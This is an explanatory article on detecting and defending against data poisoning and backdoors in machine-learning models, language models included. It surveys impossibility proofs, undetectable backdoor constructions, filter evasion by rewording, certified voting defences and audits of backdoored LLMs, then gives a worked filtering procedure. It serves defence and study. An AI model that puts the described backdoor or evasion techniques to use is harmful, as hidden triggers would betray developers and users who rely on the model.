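A filter may miss an attack because it measures the wrong thing, or because the attack leaves nothing to measure. The dataset-wide bias that survived 11 defences left some trace, though none of the main filters that Draganov and colleagues ran on it flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about as often as such filters flag clean ones. The researchers also trained a classifier on known examples of clean data and of four versions of the poison. It chose the right one of these five categories about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The failure of the main filters therefore doesn't prove that every filter must fail.

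### What no detector can do without assumptions

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove two limits on every detector that has to decide whether a dataset of N examples contains poison. Guessing would be wrong half the time.

In the first case, the detector knows exactly how both clean and poisoned examples are distributed. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The detector's error rate is then at least

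1/2 − (εN/2) × TV

With 10,000 examples, a contamination rate of 1% and a distance of 0.001, every detector is wrong at least 45% of the time.

In the second case, the poison may look very different from the clean data, but the detector has information only about the clean distribution. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, the detector may still need an enormous dataset. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, an error rate of 10% would require a dataset of at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images.

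An example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose clean images are equally likely to be any arrangement of pixels, and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret, randomly chosen 0.1% of the arrangements. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, so they barely overlap. But a detector without access to the secret set receives a series of random-looking images either way. Nothing distinguishes the two cases until an image repeats, which is unlikely until the number of images approaches the square root of the number of secret arrangements.

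The theorem requires one detector to work for every kind of clean data and every attack, but real photographs aren't random arrangements of pixels. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attack. A filter needs such assumptions too, because one that reliably removed poison and left clean datasets unchanged would also reveal which datasets were poisoned.

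### Triggers that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument with photographs in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to answer "cat". A photographer who liked taking pictures of cats in hats could have produced similar training data without intending an attack.

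A model can have a backdoor that no attacker planted. A model trained on ordinary ImageNet data can misclassify a picture as "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

Whether a hat is a trigger depends on who put it there and why, which the pictures don't show. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that detecting backdoors is an ill-defined task until the defender makes an assumption, and they sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes. These examples support their view but don't prove it, and they don't rule out catching a crude trigger such as a bright square.

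| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the model | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | The attacker designs poisons that don't separate |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | Searches for triggers of that form | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Filters that look for groups of examples that don't help one another | The poisons have correct labels and are useful for training |
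| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | The model also needs features that appear in only a few examples |

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with the feature when exactly k other images with it are in the training data. The output measures how strongly the model favours an image's given label. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more such image:

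s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The argument for the assumption is that a model trained without poison shouldn't respond to the trigger, while a model trained on all the poison must respond strongly, so the output has to rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted trigger first.

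To test this, the researchers added backdoors to CIFAR-10 in eight ways, poisoning between 1.5% and 10% of the images. For each, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data, usually half of it, and estimated how much each training image affects the model's output on every other image. Poisoned images should raise the model's output on one another because the model learns the same association from all of them. The researchers used an algorithm to search for the groups of images with the strongest such effect, then removed the images that appeared most often in these groups, which made up 10% of the data in seven settings and 20% in the eighth.

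Without filtering, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of test images with the trigger. After filtering, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, within one percentage point of their accuracy on ordinary images. Filtering lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier filter that also measures effects on the model did as well in six settings and discarded less of the useful information, but in one of the other settings the model classified only 71% of images with the trigger correctly.

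The assumption initially failed in one setting, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, which was enough for the models to learn the trigger fully. Adding another changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero, and the AUROC for separating poisoned from clean images was only 0.61. With subsets of 30% of the data, the AUROC was 0.99. The steep rise in the trigger's effect has to exist, but a defender who measures with the wrong amount of data can miss it.

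### Can an attacker hide a poison's influence?

The most promising reply to the impossibility arguments is that poisoned data must change what the model learns, even if the data looks ordinary. Li and colleagues based TraceGuard on this idea, but they present its ability to separate poisoned from clean data as a prediction to test, not a guarantee.

When an attack uses fewer poisoned examples, each one must have more influence on the model to produce the same effect, which should help the defender. Suppose a backdoor raises the model's output on triggered inputs by 10 units. If the attacker uses 2,500 poisoned examples, each adds 0.004 units on average. With 250, each adds 0.04.

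That influence is hard to measure. Suppose the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents needs at least 200 to work. A random half of the dataset would contain about 125 of the poisoned documents and almost never 200, so models trained on such halves would show no sign of the backdoor. Larger subsets would reveal it, but a defender who doesn't know the number of poisoned documents would have to try several sizes. The smallest attack in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests used about 750 images out of 50,000. Training 100,000 large language models to make the same measurement is infeasible, and influence estimates that need less compute are less reliable.

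Clean data also influence a model. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding one picture of it quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. Every dataset has a strongest feature, even if no one has attacked it, so a filter that always removes the images with that feature may remove the rare dogs. Influence can show which examples matter most to a model, but the developer still has to decide whether the model should learn from them.

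The argument is also weaker when the influence is spread across many examples. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the success of the dataset-wide bias, unlike that of the backdoors, depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. When so much of the data carries the bias, no small group of examples stands out for its influence.

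### Backdoors from a dishonest trainer

Some of the strongest impossibility results concern an attacker who trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could hide a backdoor in the model that lets it get any application approved by changing a few of its details.

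Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the model changes its answer. Someone who can only submit applications and see the results cannot feasibly find one that triggers the backdoor. This holds for any model, provided one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them.

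The second construction is undetectable even to someone who can inspect the whole model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Normally, the trainer draws the numbers in each list gᵢ at random from a bell curve and learns only the weights wᵢ from data. The dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the model's answer. Detecting the pattern would require efficiently solving certain high-dimensional lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

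The theorem doesn't directly limit data filters, because the trainer follows the prescribed procedure on clean examples and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably be detectable, given the success of spectral filters.

Later work has strengthened the attacks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in the lattice-based construction, an attacker without the key can craft misleading inputs more effectively than one with it, and presents a backdoor that gives the key holder a provably large advantage. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends such attacks to standard image networks. Its backdoors worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method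 can detect a faint pattern involving only a few of many features. These attackers also alter the model itself.

### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who can't find a backdoor by inspecting a model might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some agreed class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
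2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share η of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose it could make the original and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, leaving the defender only able to guess.

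With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly the larger of 1/2 and 1 − cdη, where c is a constant and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers with 1,000 features, d is 1,001, so the defender can reliably detect a backdoor only if it affects far fewer than one input in 1,000.

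A narrower backdoor is easier to detect because it is less likely to affect the small sample of inputs that the defender draws. The defender labels the sample with the function they received, learns a new function from the labeled sample, and checks whether the two functions agree at the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects none of the sample, the new function should give the honest answer at that input. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote.

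However, learning can take too long. If a class of functions has an efficient learning algorithm, it also has an efficient defence. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can perform almost any practical computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient test can distinguish two versions that behave identically. The attacker scrambles both the clean function and the backdoored one, and the defender can tell them apart barely better than by tossing a coin.

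Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and only about one random input in a million reaches an output 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few random inputs must therefore be at the end of a long series, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs too many.

The attacker in this game has more power than a poisoner, because the attacker can choose any function in the class directly. The defender also has less information than a data filter. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process and data might reveal a trigger even in a scrambled model.

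### What false labels can't hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who relies on false labels can't get the same cryptographic protection. Such an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the model has to learn it from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

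Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

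The result applies only once the defender has labelled examples of triggers, so it doesn't help find the first ones. It also doesn't cover attacks that tune the content of poisoned examples to a secret key. Kaneko obtained examples by running an existing trigger-search method on backdoored models whose triggers required several phrases to appear together. This worked for up to eight phrases, but most runs with ten phrases failed, even with 10,000 examples. When this search fails, the defender needs examples from another source, such as the incident investigations that Han and colleagues suggest for building a verified set.

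### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares defences that remove a backdoor without first detecting it to hand-washing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), whatever x and y are. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

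Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number, when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, runs the suspect model on both, and uses the two predictions to extrapolate linearly to x*. The method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs is unlikely to affect either. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

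The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features n, and the correction needs no labelled data. Learning a linear function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee predictions within 1 unit with 100 features, the basic method needs a model accurate to within 0.0005 units on most inputs.

Randomized smoothing, a better-known defence, averages a model's outputs over inputs close to x*. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper proposed a version of it, but an attacker who knows how far the averaging extends can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood. Querying the model at points spread across the full range of inputs avoids this problem.

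The guarantees require only good average accuracy from the model, which the defender can check with a modest number of clean examples. They also require the correct answers to follow a known kind of pattern. Besides linear functions, Goldwasser and colleagues cover polynomials and some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. The correct labels for photographs and text have no known structure of this kind, so the guarantees don't extend to most image classifiers or language models.

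## Combining filters with other safeguards and checking the result

Developers of most text and image models have to rely on filters that each miss some attacks. They can compensate by combining filters with different weaknesses, recording where the data came from, limiting the damage that undetected poisoned data can do, and testing the finished model.

### A procedure for 50,000 fine-tuning examples

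Suppose a company is fine-tuning a language model to answer customers' questions. Of its 50,000 training examples, staff wrote 15,000, contractors wrote 20,000, and 15,000 come from a public dataset. The counts in this example are illustrative.

1. Record each example's source, contributor and date, along with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The public dataset's publisher also lists hashes, and 400 of the downloaded examples don't match. The company discards these.
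2. Count the copies of each example and save the counts. Then remove 3,600 duplicates and near-duplicates.
3. Run two filters. One looks for words that are much more common in the outside examples than in the staff-written ones, and it flags 1,400 examples. The other is a language model that has read a sample of the dataset and judges each example, and it flags 900. Both flag the same 300, so the company sets aside 2,000 in total.
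4. Read all 300 examples that both filters flagged and a random 200 of the other 1,700. The reviewers find the same odd phrase in 60 of the 300, all by one contractor. They also notice that the first filter removed ordinary questions in Welsh, and the company restores 150 of these.
5. Look up the contractor's other work. The records show 430 more examples that passed both filters, and the company removes them.
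6. Train on the remaining examples, and keep the previous model in case the new one fails its tests.
7. Test the new model's accuracy overall and for each group of customers. Check whether its answers change when a question contains the odd phrase.

| Step | Removed | Restored | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50,000 |
| Check hashes | 400 | – | 49,600 |
| Remove duplicates | 3,600 | – | 46,000 |
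| Run two filters | 2,000 | – | 44,000 |
| Review what they removed | – | 150 | 44,150 |
| Remove the contractor's other examples | 430 | – | 43,720 |

The hash check catches changes made after publication, such as new pictures served from an expired domain. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, reports that this attack can cost as little as $60 for some image datasets. The check can't catch poison that was already in the dataset when the publisher computed the hashes.

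Two filters together catch more poisoned examples than either alone if they miss different ones. If each has a recall of 60% and their misses are independent, together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, so recall rises to 84%. The combined number of false positives is nearly the sum of the two filters' false positives. The misses won't be independent if an attacker writes poison to evade both filters, but evading both is harder when one relies on word counts and the other on meaning.

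In this example, the company found more of the suspect data through the records than through the filters. The odd phrase could still be something innocent, such as the name of a new product, so someone should investigate before the company discards a contractor's work.

Reading a sample of the data that passed the filters is less informative. If reviewers read 300 of the 43,720 examples and find no poison, they can be 95% confident only that less than about 1% of the data is poisoned. More than 400 poisoned examples could still remain, and 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

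A bias spread through all the data from one source could pass both filters, as the bias in *Phantom Transfer* did. If the company has good records, it can train three extra models, each leaving out a different source, and compare their behaviour.

### Measuring a filter when nobody knows the true poisons

The company can estimate its filters' recall by planting harmless test poisons before step 3. Suppose staff write 300 examples and keep a private list of them. In 100, a nonsense word triggers the assistant to add a soup recipe to its answer. In another 100, the trigger is an ordinary sentence. The last 100 have no trigger, but their answers slightly favour one brand of tea. After filtering, staff count how many of each kind the filters caught, then delete the rest before the final training run.

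Given three sets of 100 test poisons, the filters might catch 98, 45 and 4. The last figure is no better than chance, since the filters remove about 4% of all the data. An overall recall of 49% would hide these differences. The number of test poisons also matters, because a filter that detects groups can miss small ones, as Li and colleagues' TraceGuard did.

Privacy researchers use a similar technique. NIST describes audits that insert "canaries", which are artificial and easily identified examples, into the training data and then look for them in the model's output. Test poisons for a filter should be harder to identify than canaries. Otherwise the filter will catch them more easily than a real attacker's poisons, and its measured recall will be too high.

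Recall also doesn't show whether the missed poisons are enough for an attack to work. To find out, the company can train a trial model on a copy of the data that still contains the missed test poisons and check whether the model adds soup recipes. In one test, Li and colleagues removed only the poisons that TraceGuard detected, about 91% of the total, and the attack still worked 79% of the time.

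Deleting data can weaken an attack even if the filter is no better than chance, because some of the poison will be removed by luck. The company should therefore train another trial model after deleting the same number of examples at random. When Li and colleagues did this for a backdoor called BadCLIP++, the backdoor still worked more than 87% of the time after random deletion, compared with about 4% after TraceGuard. A further control is to delete all the known poisoned examples and nothing else, which shows the best result any filter could achieve.

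These comparisons can also show that a filter is harmful. A version of TraceGuard that always removed 5% of the data left another backdoor working 59% of the time, compared with 31% without filtering. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

The company should also run the filters on data known to be clean. The clean data should be as varied as the real data, since TraceGuard removed more from a clean mixture of sources than from any single source. The test should use staff-written examples that the word filter didn't use as its reference.

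People who know how the filters work should also try to get test poisons past them. They need to measure the attack's success as well as the filter's recall, because changes that hide a poison may also stop it from working. Some evasions take little effort. Rewording captions, for example, got most of one attack's poisons past TraceGuard.

The table lists problems that these tests and records can reveal.

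| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The filter catches only one kind of poison | Recall is high for one kind of test poison and near chance for the others |
| The team has tuned the filter to its own test poisons | Recall drops on new ones written by someone else |
| Both filters have the same weakness | The same test poisons get past both |
| The filter removes rare but good data | Accuracy falls for a small group while overall accuracy barely changes |
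| The filter has no real skill | Random deletion weakens the attack just as much |
| The filter treats natural variety as an attack | It removes as much from clean data as from suspect data |
| The missed poisons are enough for the attack | The trial model learns the planted behaviour despite high recall |
| Deduplication hides a repeated attack | The saved counts show many copies from one contributor |
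| Someone changes the data after filtering | The hashes no longer match |
| Test poisons remain in the final data | The private list matches examples in the training set |

Some errors will remain hard to confirm. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, a summary of detection techniques, notes that it is difficult to tell poisoned examples from legitimate but unusual ones. Having two people review the same examples separately at least shows how often they disagree.

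### Limiting the damage from undetected poison

Some safeguards work without identifying poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every new input. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding a poisoned example affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

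Suppose 50 models sort customers' messages, and 31 vote "complaint" while 19 vote "question". Each poisoned example can at most move one vote from "complaint" to "question", which narrows the gap by two. Five poisons could bring the vote to 26–24, and "complaint" would still win. A sixth could produce a tie. The vote therefore withstands five added poisons, or six if the tie-breaking rule favours "complaint". In general, if the winning class c has n_c votes, the number is

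ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′))/2⌋

The maximum is over the other classes c′, and t_c′ is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. So a vote guaranteed to withstand up to five added examples is guaranteed to withstand only up to two altered ones.

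The guarantee needs no assumption about what the poison looks like, but it requires training to give the same model every time from the same data. A filter that compares examples across the whole dataset can also undermine the guarantee, because one poisoned example could change which examples the filter removes from many parts. Filtering each part separately avoids this.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model is trained on much less data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training examples. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples that the vote is certain to withstand for at least half of the test images.

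| Models | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as the vote is right on fewer than half |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 models in Tran and colleagues' experiments were over 92% accurate. Even a unanimous vote among k models can withstand at most k/2 poisoned examples, so protecting against 250 would require at least 500 models, each trained on about 100 examples. Voting worked better on handwritten digits, which are easier to learn. With 1,200 models trained on about 50 digits each, the vote was 95.9% accurate, and for at least half of the test images, it withstood 448 changes to the training data.

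A variant gives much better results if the attacker can change only labels. All the models share features learned from the whole set of images, but each uses the labels from just one part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and the vote withstood 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can also add or alter images, because every model depends on all of them.

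In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested the original method on 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with 16. Training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one, because the researchers made each of the 16 smaller. Classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds with 16 models and 15 seconds with one.

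A vote among 16 models is guaranteed to withstand at most eight poisoned images, but it sometimes withstood far more. Wang and Feizi added a one-pixel trigger and false labels to 1,281 images, and the backdoor worked 67% of the time against a single model but only 0.4% of the time against the vote. Each of the 16 models was trained on about 80 of the poisoned images, too few to learn such a subtle trigger. When the trigger was a large black square, the vote hardly helped, and the backdoor worked 99% of the time.

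This suggests that splitting the data might also help against language-model backdoors that need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. Dividing 250 poisoned documents among 16 models would give each one about 16. But each model would be much less capable because it would be pretrained on less text, and combining free-form answers is harder than counting votes for a label.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by using each part of the data to train several models, which strengthens the guarantee. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, the original and refined methods are both within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided they use the learning algorithm that needs the least data. Better protection would then have to come mostly from models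 that learn from fewer examples.

Differential privacy, a technique for protecting individual records, also limits each example's influence. NIST lists it as a defence against targeted poisoning but warns that it may reduce accuracy. In its basic form, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy setting, not the contamination rate. For m poisoned examples, the limit grows to e^(mε). With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, but with 250 the limit is about 70 billion times, which is too high to offer any protection.

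### Auditing the finished model

An audit of the trained model may find a backdoor that the filters missed. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested such audits on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor had the model's weights and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, label them as safe, or write negatively about either everything or one person.

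The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, inserted each one into about 150 test prompts, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it, and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

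These results are optimistic because the real trigger was always on the list and the researchers inserted it where it had appeared in training. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers, and trying every pair of those tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates. A first-place ranking can also mean little. In one model trained to label requests as safe or harmful, the trigger hardly stood out because 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe.

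To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how sensitive the link between input and behaviour is to the model's parameters. Real triggers reduced this sensitivity much more than most jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates that reduced it by less than 20% removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers.

Backdoors triggered by a topic can be easier to find because related phrases also trigger them. A model with a backdoor for references to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time. But when the trigger is discussion of a particular person, a search through tokens is unlikely to find it unless the auditor already suspects that person.

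Backdoors also shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while scores on three other tests changed little. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. However, they measured the shifts against matching clean models, which their auditor doesn't have.

The company in the example is in a better position because it has the training data. Instead of random tokens, it can test words and phrases that are unusually common in the examples its filters removed. It can also fine-tune a comparison model on the staff-written examples alone. An audit that finds nothing would still be weak evidence that the model has no backdoors, since no method in ToxScreen reliably found every one.

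### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance covers most of the steps in the procedure. It advises organisations to track where data came from in a signed log that users can add to but not rewrite, verify hashes, and have whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. It also recommends removing duplicates, running anomaly detection before training, and cleaning the data again before every training or fine-tuning run. It suggests combining several models so that poison may affect only some of them. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), addresses the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others.

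The guidance also recommends safeguards beyond filtering for data from the web. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times twice a month, so an attacker can time edits to be copied before anyone corrects them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. For pages collected from across the web, it suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites.

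The agencies call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a particular filter. They say dataset curators and model providers should ideally supply evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. Tests using planted poisons, random deletion and clean data would provide suitable evidence.

In its 2025 report, mainly a catalogue of attacks and defences, NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommends combining filtering with access controls and records of where data came from. It warns that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and that filtering works less well when the poison is a small share of the data. If an attack succeeds, poison forensics can trace it to the training examples responsible. On the report's page, NIST lists a corrected file from April 2025 and an error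 noted that June, which it may correct in a future revision. The joint guidance is version 1.0, from May 2025.

The joint guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but extra clean text didn't weaken the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. The guidance also says that slow changes in a model's inputs or performance are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones an attack. But Rubinstein and colleagues' "Boiling Frog" attack was gradual, so slow changes need investigating too.
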